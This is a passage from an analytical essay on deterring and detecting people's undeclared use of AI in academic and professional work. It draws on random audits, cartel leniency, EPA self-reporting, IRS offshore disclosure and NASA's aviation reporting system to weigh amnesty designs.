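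An institution that plans to ask for drafts should therefore say so before the work begins. NeurIPS expects audit trails to become normal, but its 2026 authors had to produce one after submitting. Once people know that drafts count as evidence, some may produce them for show, so drafts will probably become somewhat weaker evidence too, though more slowly than a hidden mark. Collecting them constantly from everyone would also feel like surveillance. It seems enough to ask people to keep their drafts for a fixed period and to request them only when there's a question about the work.

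### Random audits

In a random audit, the institution picks some work by lot, including work whose authors declared no AI use, and examines it closely. The draw doesn't depend on writing style, so non-native writers are no more likely to be audited than anyone else. Publicity also helps, since an audit deters people only if they know it might happen.

An audit can prove only as much as its methods allow, such as reading drafts and talking to the author, but an institution has time to use those methods carefully on a few pieces of work. Say a consulting firm audits 40 of its 200 reports each year, and an audit proves undeclared AI use in 60 percent of the reports that contain it. An analyst who hides her use then has a 12 percent chance of being caught through audits alone. With D at 10 days' pay, F and R together must exceed about 73 days' pay to keep her honest, compared with 190 when q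 was 5 percent.

Audits also show how well the other measures are working. If the firm audits 100 reports and establishes undeclared use in 15, auditing every report would establish it in about 15 percent, give or take 7 points. Allowing for the cases that audits miss, the true rate would be nearer 25 percent. An institution that investigates only suspicious work can't make this estimate, and may never learn that its detector misses most AI use. At ICML, Kim and colleagues' Pangram sample similarly suggested that violations were far more common than the hidden marks had indicated. The sample had no consequences for individual reviewers.

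### Questions and reports from colleagues

Talking with the author is often the quickest way to check whether they understand the work and can defend its choices. The conversation can't establish who wrote the sentences, because people may fully understand text that a chatbot drafted, or explain their own work badly when nervous. MIT's committee recommends oral exams, and take-home assignments followed by a conversation in class. This method still works well when people know about it, because the obvious way to prepare is to learn the material, as the teacher intended.

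The questioner should also ask directly whether and how the author used AI. Some authors will say yes, especially if a denial later proven false carries a heavier penalty.

Colleagues sometimes witness AI use that software can't detect, such as someone pasting a client's data into a chatbot. ICML has a form for reporting suspected misconduct, and its chairs or an oversight committee investigate. A first-hand account can be strong evidence. A report that a text "sounds like AI" is weaker evidence than a detector score, since nobody has measured that colleague's error rate and the colleague may be a rival. Colleagues will report less if people become more discreet about using AI, or if those who report it suffer for doing so.

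### From a flag to a finding

A flag from any of these sources should only open an inquiry. The detector in the earlier example flagged 160 texts correctly and 40 wrongly. If the institution punishes everyone flagged, it catches 80 percent of concealment and punishes 5 percent of innocent people. Suppose it first hears each person out and looks at their drafts. This clears nine out of ten of the innocent people flagged, but also a third of the guilty, because the institution can't establish what they did. It would then make about 107 correct findings and 4 wrong ones.

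The detection probability has dropped from 80 to 53 percent. With D at 10 days' pay, the losses needed to keep people honest rise from 2.5 to about 9 days' pay, which an ordinary written warning could cover. In return, the institution makes 36 fewer false findings. This is worthwhile when q is fairly high to begin with. When q is already low, the lost detection does more harm, and random audits are a better way to recover it than skipping the hearing.

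The institution should tell the person privately what raised the question and which part of the rule they may have broken, and give them time to reply before it reaches a finding. They may have used AI only for exempt copy-editing or for translation. They may also not have known which rule applied to them. In the ICML survey, 124 of the 1,281 reviewers who answered a question about which policy they had been given said they were unsure. The person can offer drafts or talk through the work, but missing drafts shouldn't count against them unless the rule required people to keep drafts.

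The person who decides a case should not be the one who raised the flag, and should need more than a detector score. ICLR, for example, used detectors only to pick out papers for closer checking. A hidden mark is much stronger evidence, but the reviewer should still get a hearing. ICML's figure of 0.0001 covers only coincidence, and the reviewer might have another explanation that nobody thought to check.

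## Rewarding the first to come forward: evidence from cartel law

A colleague who took part in undeclared AI use has a reason to keep quiet about it. Competition authorities have the same problem with cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or share out customers. Their main answer is a leniency programme, which spares the first member to confess from the penalty in return for evidence against the others. Each member then has to worry that a partner will report it, as well as that the authority will catch it.

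In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a lone offender who keeps quiet can be caught only through the authority's own checks. But when one member of a cartel confesses, the probability of detection, q, rises close to one for all the others. A leniency programme can therefore lead members to confess even if the authority would rarely have caught anyone by itself.

### How the American programme started to work

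The US Department of Justice first offered leniency in 1978. A firm that reported a cartel before an investigation began could escape prosecution, but prosecutors could still refuse leniency. Hammond (2000), then the department's director of criminal antitrust enforcement, said in his speech *Fighting Cartels* that this version drew few applications and uncovered no international cartels.

In August 1993 the department made three changes. Immunity became automatic for the first firm to report before an investigation. A firm could still qualify after an investigation had begun, though not automatically. When a firm earned automatic immunity, so did every director, officer and employee who came forward with it and cooperated. That last change probably mattered a lot, because the executives who decide whether a firm confesses may face prison themselves.

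Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month, according to Hammond (2002), in *Status Report*. The congressional watchdog's later count, in GAO's *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), is slightly lower, at about 11 a year for 1998 to 2002. Firms had a lot to gain by coming first. In a cartel of graphite electrode makers, the first to confess paid no criminal fine, the second paid $32.5 million, the third $110 million and the fourth $135 million. (Fines also depend on a firm's sales, so its place in the queue explains only part of these differences.)

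Hammond attributed the improvement largely to certainty. "Uncertainty in the qualification process will kill an amnesty program," he said, and he admitted that prosecutors had let off some applicants they would much rather have prosecuted. But penalties also rose over the same years. Before the reform, the largest American antitrust fine had been under $3 million, and by 2000 five companies had paid fines of $100 million or more. We therefore can't tell from the American figures how much of the improvement came from a predictable reward and how much from a severe penalty. Hammond thought a programme needed both, along with a real fear of detection.

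The vitamin cartel shows what happens when that fear is missing. In 1997 the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche pleaded guilty to fixing the price of citric acid and paid $14 million. Investigators told the company they were also looking into vitamins and invited it to cooperate. Its executives denied everything and kept leading the cartel. Another member, Rhône-Poulenc, then confessed and paid no fine, while Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500 million.

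### Two offenders who can each report

Economists have modelled why this works. Motta and Polo showed in 2003 that an authority without the resources to prevent cartels can use leniency to break up more of them and shorten its investigations. Spagnolo argued in 2005 that leniency undermines trust within a cartel, and that the best programme would use the others' fines to reward the first to report. Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, summarise both results, then turn to one-off offences by a group, such as insider trading. A single paper or client report resembles these offences more than it resembles a cartel that runs for years.

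In the version that Landeo and Spier took into the laboratory, the full fine is 900. If both offenders stay silent, the authority catches them 40 percent of the time. If only one reports, it catches the silent one 90 percent of the time. The first to report pays 420 under mild leniency and 300 under strong leniency, while the second always pays 900. When both report, each has an even chance of being first. An offender's expected fine is then:

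| Policy | Neither reports | Only she reports | Only her partner reports | Both report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leniency | 360 | 900 | 810 | 900 |
| Mild leniency | 360 | 420 | 810 | 660 |
| Strong leniency | 360 | 300 | 810 | 600 |

Under strong leniency, an offender does better by reporting, whatever her partner does, even though both would pay less if neither reported. Under mild leniency, she should report only if she thinks there is more than about a 29 percent chance that her partner will. If both offenders think the chance is that high, mild leniency is the better policy, because both still report and each pays 660 on average, compared with 600 under strong leniency.

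Landeo and Spier also consider larger groups, where the best policy gives each successive reporter a smaller discount. A discount for the second reporter is most useful when the first one's evidence might not be enough to convict the second.

In *Ordered Leniency*, Landeo and Spier (2018) had 288 students play in pairs for money. Among those who committed the offence, 6 percent reported it without leniency, 76 percent with mild leniency and 90 percent with strong leniency. They had 90 seconds to decide, but those who reported under either leniency policy took less than three seconds on average. The detection rate rose from 53 percent without leniency to 96 percent with mild leniency and 99 percent with strong leniency.

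However, leniency didn't reduce offending. Of the 48 pairs under each policy, 35 committed the offence without leniency, 40 with mild leniency and 39 with strong leniency. The theory had predicted 44, 22 and 33. The small increase could easily be chance, but the large predicted fall didn't happen. Landeo and Spier suspect that many participants expected to report first. Someone sure of coming first under strong leniency expects a fine of 300, when the average is really 600. A journal or employer that copied this design might uncover much more concealment without preventing any.

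### Whether leniency prevents cartels

A rise in confessions could mean that leniency works in practice or that there are more cartels, and nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, got around this by studying when cartels were discovered in 20 years of American cases. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump right after the 1993 reform. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later decline because fewer remain to be found. Miller's tests are consistent with both effects, though growing fines could have produced some of the same pattern.

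Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Commission's first leniency programme, introduced in 1996, had made collusion harder. The Commission did not give the first firm to confess automatic immunity until February 2002 (Marx and Zhou). Brenner's finding fits Hammond's view that discretion ruins a programme, but comparing two legal systems can't show whether that view is correct.

Laboratory experiments let researchers count every cartel. In *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) had 52 groups of three students set prices over at least 20 rounds. In most versions of the game, a group could discuss prices before setting them if all three members agreed to, which counted as forming a cartel.

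| Rules | Share of rounds with a cartel | Share of rounds with prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 47% | 60% |
| 15% chance of a fine | 27% | 50% |
| 15% chance of a fine, plus leniency | 13% | 16% |

Individual students were about as willing to discuss prices when leniency was available as when there were only fines. Cartels became rarer because one student in a group of three more often refused when the other two were willing.

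Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (2009; final version 2012). Fines alone made cartels rarer but raised the prices that cartels charged. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable, which can happen because members can use the threat of reporting to punish anyone who undercuts the agreed price. Paying whistleblowers a reward brought prices down to the competitive level. In a 2015 follow-up, the same group found that a high fine combined with leniency deterred cartels strongly even when the authority had no chance of detecting them by itself, because participants feared that other members would report them.

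A badly designed leniency programme can make price-fixing profitable. Suppose two firms would each gain 15 from fixing a price, the fine is 100 and the chance of detection is 20 percent. The expected fine is 20, which is more than the gain, so neither firm takes part. If the authority then offers a 90 percent discount to any firm that reports, both can fix the price, report it and pay 10 each, which leaves each firm 5 ahead. Hinloopen and Soetevent, following Spagnolo, call such a programme exploitable. The authority can prevent this by giving the large discount only to the first firm to report. If the second firm has to pay the full 100, the two pay 55 on average, far more than the 15 each gains.

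These experiments let participants exchange little more than prices. *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust* (Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek, 2020) let them chat freely, and leniency only delayed cartels. Participants used the chat to build trust and resolve conflicts, and few reported their partners. Co-authors and colleagues also talk freely, so this result is a better guide to how they would behave than the more encouraging ones.

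### When a confession leads to other claims

A competition authority can waive its own fine, but it can't normally stop customers from suing. According to Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues, the airline Lufthansa reported an air cargo cartel and paid no fine, but the railway company Deutsche Bahn then sued it for €1.76 billion. The truck maker MAN also avoided a fine by being the first in its cartel to confess. It now faces damage awards in Spain and is still defending claims in several other countries, according to *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence* (Brisset and Peterlé, 2025).

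Brisset and Peterlé tested the effect of such claims in a game with two sellers who could chat. Once the authority opens an investigation, it has a 75 percent chance of proving the cartel. The fine is 5, but the first seller to report pays only 1. If the sellers charged the highest possible price, their customers can claim a total of 9, or 4.5 from each seller. From these figures, we can calculate each seller's average loss if the two agree in advance to stay silent and if they agree in advance to report.

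| Who pays the first reporter's damages | Both stay silent | Both report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because customers can't sue | 3.75 | 3 |
| The reporter | 7.13 | 7.5 |
| The other seller | 7.13 | 7.5 |
| A public fund | 7.13 | 5.25 |

Without lawsuits for damages, the two sellers do better if both report. With lawsuits, they do worse if both report, because a report makes conviction certain and therefore the damages too. Shifting the reporter's share of the damages to the other seller doesn't help on average, because the other seller pays what the reporter saves. Paying that share from a fund financed by fines does help, because then neither seller has to pay it.

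In the experiment, sellers applied for leniency less often when customers could sue, and the fund partly reversed the drop. There were also more cartels when customers could sue, although the theory had predicted fewer. Perhaps the sellers trusted each other more once reporting had become expensive. Bodnar and colleagues had found that the possibility of lawsuits led to fewer but more stable cartels when participants could only announce prices, and that these effects were much weaker when participants could chat.

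The United States tried to fix this problem in 2004. Until then, a firm that confessed could still owe customers three times the damage done by the whole cartel. Congress cut this to the actual damage the firm itself had caused, provided the firm helped the customers with their case. The GAO counted 78 leniency applications in the six fiscal years before the change and 81 in the six after. Successful reports of cartels that the Justice Department hadn't known about rose from 17 to 33, but other countries were introducing leniency programmes at the same time. Defence lawyers told the GAO that relief from civil claims had helped slightly and that prison and corporate fines mattered more. So protection from later claims seems useful, but it can't make up for a weak penalty.

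### Applications since 2015

OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) reported that leniency applications in the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2021. Applications have partly recovered since. OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023 across a wider group of countries, the most since 2016, but the OECD's review of the decade shows a 20 percent drop in 2024.

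The rise of private damages claims is one likely cause of the long decline in leniency applications. The European Union's rules on such claims were not in effect in every member state until 2017, and applications fell faster in several places that had recently introduced private claims. But applications fell just as steeply in countries with a long history of these claims, including the United States, according to an article published by PYMNTS. In *The Decline in U.S. Criminal Antitrust Cases*, Ginsburg and Cheng suggest that firms now face large fines in so many countries that leniency in any one is worth less.

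Firms may also have become less afraid of detection. In 2020, when the pandemic kept investigators at home, surprise inspections fell by 64 percent and leniency applications by 46 percent. The OECD also raises the possibility that authorities came to rely on confessions and put less effort into finding cartels themselves. An institution that invites people to confess undeclared AI use could likewise come to rely on confessions and cut back its audits.

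Leniency remains important in the largest cases. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) found that 11 percent of enforcement actions in 2025 began with a leniency applicant, but that figure appears to include non-cartel cases, to which leniency doesn't apply. Leniency applicants started all three British cartel cases that year and two of the European Commission's three, according to JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement*. One applicant, in a case about car batteries, avoided a reported fine of $1.13 billion.

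### Where a race could start over AI use

Much undeclared AI use involves one person and a chatbot. That person has no partner who might report first, so a reward for being first gives them no reason to hurry. A race to report is possible only if several people know about the concealment and each would suffer if it came out, as with co-authors, project teams, or a contractor and subcontractor who both answer to the client.

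Suppose two authors both know that a chatbot invented some of the interviews in their paper. An author who confesses would lose 10 days' pay because of how people react, even if the journal forgives her completely. An author who is caught would lose 110 days' pay in total. The journal has a 5 percent chance of discovering the fabrication by itself, so if neither author reports it, each expects to lose 5.5 days' pay. That is less than the 10 she would lose by confessing, so even complete forgiveness wouldn't persuade a lone author to come forward. But if her co-author reports, she is certain to be caught. If the journal forgives only the first to report, each author should come forward once she thinks there is more than about an 8 percent chance that the other will.

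But if reporting a colleague also loses her a collaboration worth 30 days' pay, she should do it only when she puts the chance that the colleague will report her above 63 percent. Long-standing co-authors will rarely distrust each other that much, and the experiments with free conversation suggest that talking would reassure them further. A race to report seems more likely between contractors competing for the next job, or in a team that is about to break up.

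Junior staff risk more than a lost collaboration, because a doctoral student who reports a supervisor may later need a reference from them. When the GAO asked lawyers and academics about protecting cartel whistleblowers from retaliation, all 16 who took a position supported it. The Justice Department keeps leniency applicants' names confidential, but on a paper with two authors, the other author will know who reported it.

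The institution also has to decide whether the person who used the chatbot can qualify for leniency. Dutch cartel rules, as Hinloopen and Soetevent describe them, denied full immunity to a cartel's ringleader. A similar exclusion would prevent a professor who told an assistant to fabricate interviews with a chatbot from gaining leniency by reporting the assistant. But it would also silence the person who knows most about what happened. It seems better to exclude only those who pressured someone else into the breach. A co-author who knew nothing until after publication and then speaks up shouldn't need leniency.

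First-in leniency also works only when the penalty is severe, because people won't report a colleague to avoid a written warning for a minor omission. It therefore makes sense only for serious breaches, such as fabricating data or putting a client's confidential files into a chatbot. Even then, a team could exploit a rule that forgave all its members by waiting until the journal had accepted their paper and then confessing together.

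Rewarding speed can also produce hasty reports. Of the 25 leniency applications the Justice Department received in fiscal 2005, the first full year after Congress limited civil damages, 17 failed because there was no criminal violation. Officials think such applications later became rarer partly because of "markers", which hold a firm's place in the queue while its lawyers find out what happened. A journal could likewise give a worried co-author two weeks to check drafts and chat logs before making a formal report. This would also protect colleagues whose AI use turns out to have been allowed.

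### Making the promise reliable

A lone writer can still benefit from the guaranteed reward and the protection from later claims that cartel leniency offers. A rule that the editor "may take voluntary disclosure into account" leaves the reward uncertain, as the American programme of 1978 did. Courts' treatment of lawyers who admit to invented citations is similarly unpredictable. To copy the 1993 reform, a journal would have to state the conditions and the exact reduction in penalty, and apply it even to authors it would have liked to punish. It should also state whether someone can still qualify after an editor has started asking questions, and on what terms.

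Protection from later claims is harder to provide, because the journal controls only its own penalty. Suppose it forgives an author completely, but her university then opens a misconduct case that costs her 50 days' pay. Coming forward now costs her 60 days' pay instead of 10. Other claims could come from a funder, a co-author's employer or a client. FREE Policy Briefs describes the same problem with firms whose cartel also involved bribery, and recommends letting them report every offence and receive leniency for all of them in one place. A journal and a university could agree in advance that a voluntary correction won't by itself lead to a misconduct case. Where they can't agree, the journal could at least refuse to pass on the author's statement, much as European law keeps leniency statements out of damages cases unless the applicant consents.

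People who are protected from punishment should still have to help repair the harm. The Justice Department requires firms that receive immunity to compensate their American victims where possible. An analyst who admits to putting a client's files into a chatbot could keep her job, but she would still have to help the firm find out what leaked and tell the client. The firm can't promise that the client won't sue, but it should promise in writing, before anyone comes forward, not to pass the client's claim on to the employee who discloses.

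## Self-reporting and amnesties in pollution control, tax and aviation

Offering leniency to the first person to confess has little effect on someone who acted alone in hiding AI use. Factory managers, owners of secret bank accounts and pilots are often in the same position, because nobody else may know that they broke a rule. Regulators have spent decades trying to get them to come forward.

### What polluters gain by reporting themselves

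The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 for companies that discover they have broken environmental law. A civil penalty usually has one part based on the seriousness of the violation and another that takes back what the company gained from it. Under the terms in EPA (2021), a company that meets nine conditions pays nothing for the first part, and the agency won't recommend prosecution. The company must find the violation through regular audits or a similar system, before the government or a plaintiff does. It must then report the violation promptly, fix it and prevent it from happening again. If the company found the violation some other way but meets the other eight conditions, the part based on seriousness is cut by 75 percent. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm generally don't qualify.

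The EPA can still collect whatever a company gained from a violation it reports. Suppose a factory saves $50,000 by skipping a year of required waste treatment and then reports itself. If the EPA waives the rest of the penalty but takes back the $50,000, the factory ends up about where it would have been if it had obeyed the law, so it has no reason to break the law first and confess later.

Since 2008 the EPA has offered better terms to companies that have just bought a facility, provided they report violations or agree to an audit within nine months. A new owner can report a violation without admitting to having caused it. A supervisor who takes over a project and finds undeclared AI use is in a similar position, and an employer could give new supervisors a few months to correct what they inherit.

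Between 1995 and 2020, more than 10,000 organisations reported violations at nearly 28,000 facilities. More than half of these violations were failures to file reports under a law on hazardous chemicals. By its own count, quoted in EHS Daily Advisor, the agency refused relief because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times. Perhaps very few violations were that serious, but companies responsible for the worst ones may also have kept quiet. Similarly, authors who declare AI use mostly mention proofreading.

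### Who comes forward, and whether they improve

Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the Audit Policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. The policy offered everyone a lower penalty, but companies mostly used it when they had reason to think regulators were watching them.

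*Corporate self policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase use of the policy. It compared 551 companies that had reported a violation with 551 that hadn't, but regulators had discovered a violation at every company in the second group. Regulators often discover violations by inspecting, so those companies had probably been inspected unusually often. That would hide much of any effect, so Short and Toffel's result seems more believable.

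Companies that reported themselves also seem to have behaved better afterwards. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. Since firms chose whether to report, some may have been improving already. In a 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short found evidence that accidental toxic releases fell and regulators relaxed their scrutiny at facilities with clean records, but no such evidence for facilities with a history of violations. It may therefore be reasonable for an editor to check first-time confessors a little less, but exempting everyone who has ever confessed would be a mistake.

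In *Virtue or Else*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short says firms that commit to policing themselves comply better, but only under certain conditions. Her research on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act suggests that watching firms works better than warning them.

### What companies left out when no inspector came

*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) describes an experiment that Telle helped Norway's environmental agency run on companies that import goods such as toys and electronics from Asia. These goods can contain hazardous substances, and the agency had hardly checked the importers before 2007. It picked companies at random from a list of about 2,000 for one of two kinds of audit. In a self-audit, the company filled in a form of about eight pages and posted it back. In an on-site audit, an official visited and filled in the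 same form.

The agency assigned companies at random to 420 self-audits and 114 on-site audits, so the true violation rate should have been about the same in both groups. Officials found violations at 54 percent of the companies they visited, but the self-audits revealed violations at only 30 percent. If the officials found everything, the self-audits missed about 44 percent of the companies in violation. Telle puts the shortfall at 80 percent, but that doesn't match his figures. Some companies may have been ignorant of the rules rather than dishonest, and the remedy for AI disclosure would differ in the two cases.

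These companies had to answer, as authors do when a journal requires an answer about AI on its submission form. A journal could copy the experiment by having an editor go through the form with a random sample of authors while consulting their drafts and chat logs. Comparing their answers with everyone else's would show roughly how much AI use authors leave off the form.

Officials also found violations at fewer of the companies that had been audited the year before (26 percent) than of those that had not (41 percent). A visit reduced the rate by 28 percentage points, and a self-audit reduced it by 12. Most of the audits in the experiment were self-audits, so part of the improvement may only reflect companies having learned what to write on the form.

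Before the first audits, the agency had also sent letters to a random group of companies, announcing that it would check many more importers. The letters did not visibly reduce violations. The agency found them at 41 percent of the companies that got a letter and 33 percent of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Telle suspects that the companies had little reason to act before they were caught because they expected only a warning, as is usual in Norway. Announcing stricter checks may likewise fail to make people honest about their use of AI.

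### American taxpayers with secret bank accounts

For decades Americans could hide money in foreign banks at little risk, because secrecy laws kept the banks from revealing their customers. Then a former employee of UBS disclosed that the Swiss bank had been helping Americans evade tax. In July 2008 a judge let the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), demand information about the bank's American customers without naming them. UBS agreed to hand over 4,450 names.

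The IRS opened a disclosure programme in March 2009, while the case was in the news, and closed it that October. People already under investigation could not join. Participants paid six years of back taxes with interest, a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, and another of 20 percent of the value of the hidden assets. In return, they avoided prosecution. Outside the programme, someone who deliberately hid an account faced a penalty of up to $100,000 or half the account's balance, whichever was greater, for each violation.

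*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2018) used confidential tax records to measure the response. From 2005 to 2008, about 40,000 US residents a year reported a foreign account for the first time. In 2009 about 90,000 did. The extra 50,000 people reported accounts worth around $100 billion, perhaps a tenth of what American households held offshore.

Only about 15,000 people came forward through the programme. Most of the others apparently started reporting their accounts and hoped nobody would ask about earlier years, which Johannesen and colleagues call quiet disclosure. Some had probably paid their taxes and not known about the form. But the number of people reporting an account in the Cayman Islands for the first time rose from about 300 to 4,500 in a year, and the new filers' reported investment income rose too, so many must have been evading tax.

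These figures measure the combined effect of the programme and the crackdown, so they can't show what either would have done alone. Fear of detection appears to have mattered, though. Participants were more likely than quiet disclosers to have large accounts, which carried a higher risk of criminal charges, or Swiss accounts, which the IRS was investigating.

The programme's terms probably also put people off. *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2015) reproduces government figures showing that a tenth of participants owed $155 or less in tax and interest, but only a tenth owed a penalty of $13,320 or less. The penalties were so much larger because the IRS based them mostly on the size of the account. Later programmes raised the main penalty but set a lower one for minor cases.

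Authors who have hidden AI use can also make a quiet disclosure, by declaring it in their next paper and saying nothing about earlier ones. A journal that mainly wants honest declarations from now on might accept that. If it also wants to trace faults in published work, it needs the old papers corrected, and few authors will correct them if doing so leaves them much worse off than a quiet disclosure would.

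### Whether the programme encouraged more evasion

Langenmayr argues that disclosure programmes make people more willing to evade tax, because they can confess later if the risk of getting caught goes up. In her model, some people never evade tax, some evade it whatever happens, and some evade it while detection is unlikely and confess when it becomes likely. Without a programme, some of this last group would have been honest from the start.

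To test this, she compared US deposits in offshore banking centres with a weighted mix of deposits from other countries, mostly Canada, whose earlier pattern matched the American one. Both fell after the 2009 programme opened, but US deposits fell less. She found smaller gaps when she repeated the comparison for countries that had not introduced a programme.

This is fairly weak evidence of extra evasion. The comparison includes three European countries whose deposits fell sharply in early 2010, possibly because of the euro crisis. The deposit figures cover companies as well as households. People who declare an account don't have to close it, so some Americans who would otherwise have moved their money may have used the programme to keep it there legally. The argument is more convincing than the test, since people who can count on forgiveness with a light penalty have less reason to obey.

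In Langenmayr's model the government still gains revenue overall, but only because disclosures save it work. She surveyed German tax offices and got 18 replies. About 60 percent said a case took significantly less effort after a disclosure. She calculated from their estimates that a typical case took about six and a half working days with a disclosure and 56 without one. A disclosure brought in between €38,000 and €51,000 on average.

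A confession about AI use could save a similar share of the work, because an author who marks the chatbot's passages and hands over the logs spares the editor most of an investigation. But a journal collects no back taxes, so it must weigh that saving against any extra concealment the programme encourages. If an editor would need to investigate as thoroughly after a confession as without one, Langenmayr's model gives no reason to offer better terms.

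### When hiding now and declaring later is cheaper

Suppose a consulting analyst would lose 10 days' pay by declaring her AI use today, and 200 in total if the firm caught her hiding it. The firm currently has a 4 percent chance of catching her. It also has a 10 percent chance of soon getting access to staff chatbot logs, which would raise the detection rate to 50 percent. She expects that any amnesty at that point would let her declare late and lose the equivalent of 15 days' pay, the original 10 plus 5 for embarrassment.

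| Her plan | Expected loss if detection stays at 4% | Expected loss if it rises to 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hide, with no amnesty | 8 | 100 | 17.2 |
| Hide, and use an amnesty if detection rises | 8 | 15 | 8.7 |

An employee who would otherwise do best to disclose her AI use is better off hiding it and waiting if she can count on an amnesty. The firm's forgiveness has made an honest employee dishonest, even though the firm may never get the logs and she may never confess.

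The firm can fix this by charging more for a late declaration. Hiding stops being worthwhile once declaring late costs the employee more than 28 days' pay in total, and she will still come forward when detection rises as long as the total is below 100. She would lose 15 days' pay anyway, so any formal penalty between 13 and 85 days' pay meets both aims.

The World Economic Forum's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (2015), which summarises Langenmayr's research, similarly recommends that governments consider raising the fine for people who disclose if they expect detection to keep improving. The IRS warned in 2009 that later terms might be worse, then raised its charge on hidden assets from 20 percent to 25 percent in 2011 and 27.5 percent in 2012. About 18,000 people still came forward in 2011, although enforcement was also getting tougher.

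The alternative is an amnesty that carries no penalty and that nobody expects to be repeated. In the example, the analyst hides her AI use only if she is more than about 85 percent sure that the firm will offer an amnesty when detection rises. A firm that has never offered one runs little risk of this, but after three annual amnesties its staff will expect another.

People who use AI can also gain by waiting to declare it, even if the chance of detection never changes, because honesty often hurts them most when they are about to be judged. Suppose declaring costs the analyst 10 days' pay before her annual appraisal but only 3 afterwards, and the firm has a 2 percent chance of catching her before she declares. Hiding her use and then declaring it under a free amnesty after the appraisal costs her about 7 days' pay on average, so she waits. An author has the same reason to wait until a journal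 has accepted the paper.

AI disclosure rules could follow the EPA's practice of taking back what a company gained. When someone declares late, the firm could reopen the appraisal, and a journal could have an editor reconsider the acceptance. The author loses nothing by the review if AI use wouldn't have changed the decision, but otherwise shouldn't keep an advantage that honest colleagues gave up.

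### How pilots report their mistakes

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed a fatal TWA crash two months later, but the warning never reached anyone outside the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to another agency, so it asked NASA to receive the reports.

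A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a form with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may call to clarify details. They then date-stamp the strip, return it as a receipt and remove anything else that could identify the people involved. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency won't ask for the reports or use them for enforcement, and nobody has breached their confidentiality while NASA has run the program.

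The receipt is useful if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
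- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he should have noticed it.

NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

Under this arrangement, a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA loses no standing, because nobody who judges his work sees the report. Ordinary leniency can't stop people from thinking less of someone who confesses. If there is any chance that a controller noticed the mistake, the report is worth the time it takes to write. The ten-day limit also stops the pilot from waiting to see whether anyone noticed.

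NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 2,068,784 reports up to the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year. Early in the programme, about 400 arrived each month. These numbers show that people will use the system, but not whether flying has become safer or more dangerous, because more reports could mean more mistakes, more flights or an easier form. In 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, the total fell to 65,656.

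NASA doesn't verify the reports, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns, and fewer than 20 percent enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. Counting the reports of tired pilots there therefore can't show how common tiredness is. The reports are much more useful for finding particular hazards. After one about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, for instance, the airport said it would repaint and enlarge a warning mark and move it closer to the runway. The legal writer Eisenbraun asked in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* whether immunity is the vital part of the arrangement. Report totals can't answer that, because reporters get immunity and confidentiality together.

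A professional society could run a similar confidential system for AI mistakes. If a lawyer noticed that a research tool kept attaching invented page numbers to real case names, they could report it without embarrassment, and the society could warn everyone else. An institution can learn from these reports how AI use goes wrong, but correcting the record requires people to come forward by name. An editor can't correct a paper if the society has removed its title and the author's name. The aviation waiver also covers only inadvertent violations, so an equivalent for AI would protect someone who forgot to declare AI use but not someone who chose to hide it.

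### Conditions for an AI amnesty

The evidence for an AI amnesty comes mostly from these older programmes. For a person with undeclared AI use in past work, the honesty condition becomes

A < q(D + F + R),

where A is the total cost of coming forward under the amnesty and q is the chance of getting caught afterwards. Take again the professor who has undeclared AI use in several papers, and whose 5 percent chance of losing 200 days' pay makes silence cost him 10 on average. An amnesty that cut his cost of coming forward from 150 to 30 would be generous, but he would still do better to keep quiet. The university would have to raise q above 15 percent as well.

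**The university has to detect more undeclared use, and people have to see that it does.** If a careful audit proves undeclared use 60 percent of the time, the university reaches a 15 percent detection rate by auditing a quarter of its past papers, which is a lot of work. If it could get A down to 12 days' pay, it would need to audit only a tenth. Either way, it should start the audits before the amnesty opens and publish the first results while people are still deciding whether to come forward. The Norwegian letters suggest that an announcement alone does little, whereas American taxpayers had just seen UBS hand over customers' names.

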